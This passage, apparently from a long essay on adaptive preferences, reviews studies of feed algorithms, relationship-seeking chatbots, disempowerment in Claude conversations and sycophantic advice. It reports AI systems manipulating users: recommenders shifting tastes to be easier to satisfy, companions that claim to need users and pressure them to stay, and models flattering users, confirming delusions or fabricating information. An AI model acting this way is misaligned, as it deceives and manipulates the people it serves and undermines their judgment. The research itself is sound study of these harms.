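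The two standards serve different purposes. Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed in 2022 that a large departure from the baseline should flag a recommender for further investigation, and the investigators could then ask how its influence affected people's capabilities. That test alone is not enough, because it would never flag a recommender for leaving the resigned widow's wants unchanged. Someone would have to check how people like her are faring whether or not the system has changed what they want.

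### Putting limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* combines the two approaches. It starts from three claims about preferences: they come in layers, from passing urges to lasting values; they change; and people construct them partly through the tools they use. An assistant should aim at a person's true well-being, which the paper takes to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. Nobody can observe that well-being directly, so the assistant works from an estimate, under limits on how it may change her.

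The limit closest to a natural-shift baseline restricts how far her preferences may move from where they would be under a reference policy. If d measures the distance between two states of her preferences, the rule is roughly

sum over time of d(preferences with the system, preferences under the reference policy) ≤ B

where B is a fixed budget. A second cap limits the change in any one step, so the system can't use up the whole budget in an afternoon. The reference policy need not be inaction. For an educational assistant, the paper suggests a human tutor.

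A good literacy programme uses up its budget quickly when measured against inaction, but may use almost none when measured against a good tutor. Choosing the tutor as the baseline, however, assumes that a tutor's influence is good, which brings back the theory of the good that the baseline was supposed to avoid. The paper acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences encode harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve their agency.

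Another of its limits is that a person should still endorse the overall course of events when she looks back from the end. The converted Bob would easily pass that test, and so might a widow who had come to accept being ill. A separate requirement rules out the conspiracy videos: the system must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This is a modest objective standard, since it requires the system to protect the accuracy of those beliefs whether or not she asks. It would have allowed the programme in Andhra Pradesh to teach women about dirty water, but it would not help with Jayamma's case, since she presumably knew what the men at the kiln earned.

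The framework does not yet include methods for measuring the distance, setting the size of the budget or estimating people's factual errors, and it has no experimental results. It is most useful as a list of decisions that developers now make without noticing.

### Which feed counts as no influence

Field experiments on social media show that feeds change attitudes and that a baseline is hard to find on a real platform. On X, the obvious candidate is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either that feed or X's algorithmic one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

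Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely than those who stayed to view Ukraine's president positively. Their reported well-being did not change detectably, so a developer monitoring satisfaction would not have noticed a problem.

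Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not, so the supposed baseline had itself changed. A company that tested only the effect of switching its existing users to the chronological feed would conclude that its algorithm had no political effect. The two groups had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured personality differences may also explain part of the contrast.

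*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that even a chronological feed contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and then shared. The 2022 recommender study anticipated part of the problem, noting that earlier recommenders may already have shifted existing users' tastes. It proposes inferring users' original tastes from their later choices, then simulating how those tastes would have developed from the beginning. This could work for someone who joined a platform at forty, but someone who has used recommenders since she was ten may have no original adult tastes to recover.

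In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), young American adults given incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators during the 2024 election campaign also changed their views, shifting to the left on policy. In the simulation, the recommender shifted users' tastes because the new tastes were easier to satisfy. None of these experiments shows a platform doing that. They measured political opinions, and the people who built the feeds may have had other aims. A later trial gave people chatbots for a month and looked more directly at whether users came to want the product itself.

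### Feeds that researchers designed to do good

Even after someone chooses a baseline, there is a further problem, because it treats good and bad influence alike. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. For the last seven days, they reordered some people's feeds to show fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and other people's feeds to show more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer such posts and 2.48 degrees colder with more. About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. If X's ordinary feed is the baseline, both shifts depart from it by about the same amount, and both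 fail the natural-shift standard.

An objective standard could prefer the first, on the ground that people live better when they can get along with neighbours who vote differently. But a woman who thinks the other party threatens her rights may think her coldness toward it is justified, and that it would be a mistake to feel warmer only because she hadn't seen its worst supporters.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, went further by testing five feeds designed to do good. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these feeds or to a control group that kept the platforms' ordinary ones. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what everyone except the control group saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One version moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from a politically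 mixed set of reliable outlets. Together, the five feeds reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

By a preference standard based on those reports, the new feeds were slightly worse than the old ones. Judged against the baseline, they count as influence, however well the researchers meant. By an objective standard that includes trust, they were slightly better, though the evidence is thin. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being and no significant improvement in people's knowledge of the news, even among those who received extra news. A developer who added the news because being informed is a capability would have to admit that, on this measure, it didn't work. The standards need not conflict,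 since the version that ranked insulting posts lower reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant loss in people's reported experience.

These feeds could reduce users' freedom. Several replaced political posts with posts from accounts the user did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that users valued some of the removed posts. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that did the same to everyone without telling them would be shaping its users' politics without their consent. Offering each version as a setting would remove most of that objection, since anyone could decline it, but the default would still not be neutral. X already offered a choice of feeds in 2023, and 76 percent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the algorithmic one, which was the default.

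## A month with relationship-seeking chatbots: can AI-made wants count as adaptive preferences

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a month of talking to a chatbot makes people want more of it. They recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. A third had already used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily, mostly with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

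### How the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how much the chatbot tried to form a relationship without changing its other abilities. They defined relationship-seeking as humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, growing self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user. They could have instructed the model in writing to be warm, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

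So the researchers changed the model's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Using about 16,000 examples that paired a warm answer with a cold one, they trained one more list of numbers, a steering vector *v*. Adding it makes warm answers more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, they then computed

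new activations = old activations + λ · v

The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model is. At +1 the model is friendliest, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. When the simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, it hardly did.

Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole period, to a topic (their own emotional life or UK policy), and to a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

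### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a person takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them as much as ever.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the model was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking participants every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and at the end of the study how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

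In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). The gap then closed from both sides. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth session the advantage was

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

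Wanting, by contrast, increased. People with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder at the end of each week than people with a cold one. Sadness grew over the month in every group, somewhat faster with the warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

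Wanting can outlast liking for good reasons. In a long marriage, excitement fades while attachment deepens, and Kirk and colleagues considered whether something similar had happened with the chatbots. If it had, people should have felt increasingly understood. They felt better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, but that feeling declined in every group, and faster with the warm versions.

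After a month, the warm and cold groups did not detectably differ on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. Conversations with a warm version lifted people's mood, but the lift shrank over the weeks. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot more and wanted more AI company afterwards, but they ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who had debated policy. Only the policy group had improved relative to people who had a single session, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

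Engagement, attachment and the demand for more AI company all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and the full dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that relationship-seeking had risen each year, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. They think the usual training method may explain the rise. Developers collect ratings of single exchanges, when warmth has an 11-point advantage, but that advantage falls to 4 points after a month.

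By a preference standard, a moderately warm chatbot is better than a cold one. People like it more on the first day, still like it slightly more on the last, and want more of the same in future. By a capability standard, the two are about equal, because after a month the people with the warm versions were no healthier and no better connected to others. A developer who acted on that finding could make a cooler tone the default and let users change it, which would barely limit their freedom. Refusing to offer a warm version at all would limit it more, and the trial doesn't show that anyone needs that protection.

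### What the trial can't settle

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. About 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. But this share was only about 4 percentage points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, or one extra person for every 23, so most of these people would probably have shown the pattern with a cold chatbot too. The effect was larger, one extra person in 11, in a comparison of warm versions discussing emotional topics with cold versions discussing policy. Warm emotional conversation is closer to how people use companion apps.

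The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid task, and 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study, so some of the sadness may have had nothing to do with AI. Losing the task cannot explain the gap between the warm and cold groups, because both lost it. The researchers also tried a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. They told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye in their own time. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44 percent did. But people with the coldest version often said goodbye too, and the average difference between warm and cold was not significant.

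Because participants were also paid, their return each day isn't evidence that they wanted to talk to the chatbot. The comparison between the month-long and single-session groups was not randomized, and the model is much less capable than today's assistants. The warmth setting may have changed more than warmth, since in the researchers' own tests the model flattered and agreed with users far more at high settings than at low ones. The 20 conversations lasted at most ten minutes each, or little more than three hours in total, so the flat health results are weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every day.

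Whether this is a form of addiction is in dispute. The published summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, refers to "addiction-like patterns". The paper itself is more careful, noting that heavier doses usually deepen an addiction but here put people off, and that severe addiction involves continuing despite harm. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a large study of companions in everyday use, found long-term harms "consistent with behavioral addiction signs", including damage to people's real relationships. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds but no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct addiction.

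### Wants that shrank and wants that grew

The women in Andhra Pradesh wanted little because they had little, whereas the people in the trial gained a chatbot, lost nothing they had before, and ended up wanting more. Whether both cases count as adaptive preferences depends on what makes a preference adaptive.

On one account, a preference is adaptive if a person formed it because she could not have something else. By this test the participants' new wants are not adaptive, since nobody took an option away from them. Most users of companion apps probably do not fit either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 404 regular users in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots. The participants who fit best are those who had the cold chatbot, since they could not exchange it for a friendlier one and came to like it more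 over the month.

Other philosophers look at how the want came about. They would call a preference suspect if it was formed in a way that bypassed the person's own judgment, whether through frustration, as with Elster's fox, or through somebody else's design. Counting the second kind as adaptive stretches the term, because Elster excluded desires that others deliberately induce. By this test the trial gives a mixed result. People wanted more of the warm versions although they found them no more helpful, so usefulness did not drive the want. But friendships also grow through jokes and confidences, without anyone first asking whether the friend is useful. The bigger difference is that a friend's stories usually happened to him, while a chatbot makes up the stories it tells about its past. A month with a warm version also raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious by about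 5 points out of 100, though most still doubted it. A want that rests on such a belief looks more suspect if the belief came from the chatbot's manner rather than from evidence.

Commercial companions can go much further. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions claimed to need them, called the relationship irreplaceable and made love conditional on the user's investment. The users felt pressure to reassure the companion and to stay. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Knox, Bradford and colleagues propose several causes of such traits as hypotheses for others to test. One is training a system to maximise engagement, as the developers of the Chinese companion XiaoIce explicitly did. Another is serving what a user wants now at the expense of what she wants on reflection, like handing a cigarette to someone trying to quit. A want that comes from this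 sort of pressure clearly fails the process test.

On the remaining account, a preference is adaptive only if its content is bad for the person. Nussbaum judges preferences by their content when she denies that policy should give a preference for putting up with abuse the same weight as a preference for protecting one's body. Khader does the same by requiring that the preference conflict with basic flourishing. Wanting to chat to a machine in the evening is not bad in the way that wanting to stay with a violent husband is, but it becomes bad for someone if it crowds out things she needs, especially contact with other people.

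There is some evidence of crowding out, though not from the companion trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising, and their loneliness was still lower two weeks after they had gone back to AI. About 84 percent of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, so the effect did not depend on a bond with the chatbot. Some had asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Even an assistant designed to be impersonal could therefore reduce the time its users spend with others.

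The evidence that companions cause harm is less direct. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained AI companionship predicted less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing, but people whose friends are drifting away may also be more likely to turn to a companion. On the present evidence, the trial participants' wants therefore do not count as adaptive preferences under the content test, but it is unclear whether heavy users' wants do.

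### A carer who can't go out in the evening

Suppose a man looks after his bedridden wife and can rarely leave the house at night. His friends have stopped calling. He talks to an AI companion most evenings and says he prefers it to anything else he could do. His want grew out of a shortage, and its object is something a company supplied, so he resembles both the village women and the trial participants.

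| What makes a preference adaptive | Woman in Andhra Pradesh who did not ask for clean water | Trial participant who came to want more AI company | Carer who prefers his companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few options | Yes, she had known nothing else | No, she lost no options | Yes, he cannot go out |
| A bad process | Doubtful, since nobody set out to shape her wants | Partly, because warmth raised wanting without adding help | Only if the app presses him to stay |
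| Bad content | Yes, the water was making her ill | Not on a month's evidence | No, unless it keeps him from people he could see |

The companion probably does him some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and better than YouTube or keeping a journal. In another, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions are useful to isolated people, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially for those with little human support. The man could therefore benefit from the companion more than most people would, but it could also harm him more.

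A measure of loneliness could miss the loss. Symons and Sanwoolu (2025), in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, define loneliness as unchosen isolation combined with a lack of the social goods the person desires. By that definition, the man is lonely while he misses his friends. If the companion teaches him not to miss them, he stops being lonely, even though he sees nobody. Sen's objection to measuring deprivation by discontent applies here unchanged.

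As with the woman in the new town, we can find out what he prefers by giving him the option he lacks. A local charity might send a sitter on Thursday nights so that he can go out. If he rings his friends the first week, his preference for the companion was like a Pirzada woman's preference for the veil with her family's approval, the best bundle on offer. Or he may go out a few times, find the conversation hard work, and return to the companion. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults' romances with AI, describes how this could happen. Some users said they could focus almost entirely on their own needs, and the paper warns that getting used to this may make the give and take of human relationships feel like a burden. His preference for the companion would then have begun as a response to a shortage and continued after the shortage ended.

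The companion serves him well under a preference standard that counts only his choices among the options he has. Under a capability standard, it is still better than nothing, but he lacks the real freedom to see his friends. The charity can pay for the sitter without reducing his freedom. Taking the companion away for his own good would be paternalistic, and it would leave him in silence until the sitter arrives.

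Knox and colleagues judge harm by comparing a user's situation with what it would be without the companion and with a more responsibly designed one. The man is probably better off than he would be with no companion, but he may be worse off than he would be with one that reminded him to ring his sister.

### Does the word "adaptive" explain anything?

The three accounts disagree about nearly every case, which may mean the label isn't very useful. The philosopher Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that if the preferences usually given as examples are bad for the people who have them, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are bad.

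In the trial, the people who worry researchers are those who had the warm chatbot, although they were not adjusting to any shortage. Those who had the cold one did adjust to what they were given, and nobody thinks they need rescuing. Or suppose two users spend the same three hours a night with the same companion, and both have stopped seeing friends. One began because she was isolated, the other because a colleague recommended the app. If the habit is bad for one of them, it is hard to see why it would be better for the other.

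Someone could answer that a history of having no alternatives is still a reason to check what the person would want if she had some. Dorsey can accept this, since his argument is about what makes a preference bad for someone, and researchers can still decide which preferences to examine further.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) makes a different objection, that most of the classic examples involve no change in preference. Baber distinguishes desire, a felt craving, from preference, a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. In Baber's example, a dieter can train herself not to crave cheese, but she would still choose it if it stopped making her fat. Likewise, the fox preferred the grapes all along and deceived himself about it. Women who did not protest about dirty water had not come to prefer it. They saw no sign that their situation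 could change, and they acted when they learnt that it could.

This lets a preference theorist say much of what Nussbaum wanted to say without a list of goods. The carer plausibly ranks his evenings like this:

1. with friends
2. with the companion
3. alone

He gets the second and cannot do better for now. He would still be better off with the first, even in a week when he does not miss anyone. Unlike a satisfaction score, the theory also explains why finding him company is better than teaching him to do without it.

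Baber's distinction reveals a gap in the trial's evidence. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness and stated intentions, but a person can feel sadder about losing a chatbot and still rank her friends above it. To learn whether her ranking had changed, they would have had to offer her a choice between an evening with the chatbot and an evening with a friend, both before and after the month.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes really change, and gives the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973 as a case. The hostages came to side with their captors, and one of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike the fox, the hostages did not take what they had previously wanted when it came within reach. This is awkward for the theory, which implies that if Ehnmark's new preference would have survived full information, leaving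 with the robbers would have been better for her than staying behind. Baber can reply that such cases are rare. That is reasonable for villages in India, where circumstances mostly limit what women can get without changing what they prefer. It is less reassuring for AI companions. A company can give the same personality to millions of people and has a commercial reason to want their preferences to change, so real changes may not stay rare.

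Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, considers the case where the change is real. The argument relies on transformative experiences, which change a person so deeply that she comes to value different things. After such a change, the things she has adapted to may be better for her than the alternatives would be. But before the change, she may have been better off going through a different one. So the same preference can be good for her from one point in her life and bad for her from another, and Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of wellbeing.

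Both can be true, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a shy girl of seventeen could spend the next five years mostly with an AI companion, or could join a theatre group and make friends there. At twenty-two, her life would be worth 6 with the companion or 8 with the theatre group. She chooses the companion. By twenty-two she finds groups exhausting, so pushing her into one then would give her a life worth only 4. The companion is better for her at twenty-two (6 against 4), even though choosing it at seventeen was worse for her (6 against 8).

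A developer deciding what to offer new users should compare 6 with 8. For users who already depend on the companion, the comparison is between 6 and 4, and that a want should never have developed is not a reason to stop satisfying it. Bob's original and converted selves gave opposite verdicts on the conspiracy videos, and by Terlazzo's argument each verdict may be right for a different decision. But the converted self's verdict is less safe for a company to rely on. A company that has already shaped its users could cite their present good as a reason to continue, and that would not justify shaping the next group in the same way.

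### What remains of the extension

If these critics are right, the fact that an AI system made someone want something does not by itself show that getting it does her no good. People could still object to apps that press their users to stay, but mainly because of how the company treats those users. Manipulating someone can wrong her even if she ends up content and no worse off.

The argument that users' satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit also holds, because it doesn't depend on calling their preferences adaptive. The trial supports it on a small scale, since people rated the warm versions as more engaging all month but showed no measurable gain in their health or social lives. Even someone who accepts everything Baber says about preferences would have to look beyond those ratings and consider what people would choose if they had better options.

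Given the critics' objections, anyone who thinks an AI-shaped desire is bad for a person has to identify what she is losing because of it and show that she is losing it. With companions, the obvious candidate is time with other people, but three hours of conversation over a month was too little to show whether that time shrinks. The loss may be easier to test for when an AI system takes over something a person used to do for herself, such as making up her own mind.

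## Users who like having AI decide for them: preferred dependence and independent judgment

Preferred dependence is reliance on AI that a person wants to keep even though it weakens her own ability. A woman who lets a chatbot settle her arguments, write her messages and weigh up her job offers may worry much less, but she may also get worse at doing these things alone and be happy with the exchange. If she does not mind the loss, her ratings of the chatbot will not show it, so researchers have to look at what people hand over to AI and what they can still do without it.

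### What people hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it. The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

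Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above the environment when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but run short of time and submit a chatbot's draft that does not express her view.

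Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether that kind of conversation could lead to one of these results. A small Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three forms and checked for signs that the distortion had happened.

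| Form | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Delegated value judgments | The user systematically relies on Claude to say what is right | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Outsourced actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

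Severe cases of each form therefore occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Rates also differed widely between topics. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential of any form, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

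These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not track someone who asks for one small decision in each of fifty conversations.

In the most common pattern of outsourced action, Claude wrote a complete script. Some users asked for romantic messages, received the exact wording, emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending, and then came back for the next message. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users actively sought these answers and that Claude complied without pushing them in any direction. Unlike the simulated recommender, which had to steer its users towards tastes it could satisfy, a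 chatbot can take over a person's decisions just by doing what she asks.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8 percent had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than this for all three forms. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. But if they had noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should have been lower. A preference standard that relies on these ratings would count these conversations as better than average.

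Approval was well below the baseline in rated conversations where users had visibly adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its scripts. Some had sent an ex-partner or a relative a message that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The instructions for classifying outsourced actions count a case only if the user connects both the action and her regret to the AI, so someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the reply would not be counted. The low ratings therefore show that some users came to regret these conversations, but not how often acting on Claude's advice turns out badly or whether people turn against delegation once they have tried it.

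In cases of distorted belief, approval stayed above the baseline even among users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent angry messages because of it, and most still believed it. We should expect their continued approval, since people have no reason to regret acquiring a belief they don't know is false.

Preference theorists can judge both results without a list of goods. They can judge the scripts by what users preferred afterwards, and the false beliefs by what users would prefer if they knew the facts. A developer who looks only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has neither piece of information.

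Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reward such answers. From 3,600 candidate prompts, they selected 360 that a model instructed to be as validating as possible tended to answer in disempowering ways. They collected 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, to pick the highest-scoring of N randomly chosen answers. The larger N is, the more the choice reflects the preference model's scoring.

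With a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little as N grew. On these prompts, the model did not reproduce the preference of Claude's users for such answers, but it did not reduce users' exposure to them either. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result gives little indication of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

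In one of their examples, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten by one and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for forty-five. The other gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. If these scores follow the choice formula with β = 1, raters would pick the first answer about 73 percent of the time.

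Sharma and colleagues treated the first answer as supporting disempowerment, which seems harsh. A hungry, tired person wanted someone else to make a small decision for an afternoon, and the advice was good. They admit that their grader was noisy and sometimes labeled otherwise identical advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained on these labels might get a chatbot that keeps telling users the decision is theirs without making them any better at deciding.

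### Advice that takes the user's side

Delegating a judgment does the most damage when the adviser is biased towards the person asking. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

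Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum, read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done, and then wrote to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

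| Effect of flattering advice | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

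In the live chat, participants who received flattery were 25 percent more convinced of their own case and 10 percent less willing to put things right than those who received criticism. In their letters, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattery. Their judgments did not depend on whether the reply had a warm, human tone or whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. They trusted replies they thought came from an AI less, but followed them just as much.

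The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The effects combine those of flattery and criticism, and Cheng and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. In the live chat, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because the community had already judged them, though a majority can also be wrong. All the results concern intentions after a single exchange.

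Flattering replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may explain much of the effect, since it is hard to judge a quarrel after hearing only one side. Many participants still described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A preference standard favours the flattering adviser, because people rate it more highly and want to use it again. A capability standard favours an adviser that helps the user understand the other person's view of the dispute. A developer could provide one without restricting users, since they could still reject that view.

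### Fit with a person's values, or the ability to judge

Much of this flattery would not count as value distortion in the Claude study, because Sharma and colleagues exclude cases where the AI mainly endorses a value judgment the user already holds. If a man thinks he was right to miss his sister's wedding and Claude agrees, the judgment is still his. The conversation could count as distorting his beliefs if Claude also confirmed something false about his sister, but not simply because he felt more pleased with himself afterward.

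They draw the line there because they hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own values risks disempowering a person even if it means to help her. This protects users from the presumption that Narayan and Jaggar criticised in Western feminists. But it also makes the measure depend on a person's existing values, however she acquired them. If the brick worker Jayamma had wanted help being content with a lower wage than the men's, a chatbot that gave it could have scored perfectly. Sharma and colleagues accept a similar consequence. On their definition, a prisoner with very little freedom can still be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values.

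They treat lost skills the same way. They argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Losing a skill matters only if the skill is necessary for one of those things. They apply this rule to students in their instructions for classifying conversations. If a student has Claude write a midterm paper for a science class and submits it as her own, they rate the potential for outsourced action as "none", although they note that this could undermine her learning. If the paper is for an ethics class, they rate it as "mild".

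Under a capability standard, what matters is whether either student could have written the paper. The low rates of severe disempowerment do not show that users have kept their abilities, because the rate of outsourced action would have been the same if every science student in the sample had submitted Claude's work. A single transcript could hardly measure a loss of ability anyway, since a decline can be detected only by testing the same person more than once.

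A capability standard need not count every lost skill as a loss, because what people can do with tools is part of what they can do. The neighbour who could drive to the polling station had the capability to vote, although she could not have walked 200 kilometres. A lost skill matters if it leaves a person less able overall to do or be something important. That depends on how much ability she loses and on what happens when the tool is missing or wrong.

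### Do people lose abilities they hand over?

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence that people's skills can decline when they rely on AI. In the study closest to everyday professional work, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at several centres who performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can point out suspicious areas during the procedure. After several months of routine AI use, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it had declined significantly.

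This evidence is worrying because it concerns trained doctors and a result that does not depend on how competent they felt. But the study was observational, so it cannot fully rule out that something else changed over the same months, such as which patients had examinations without AI.

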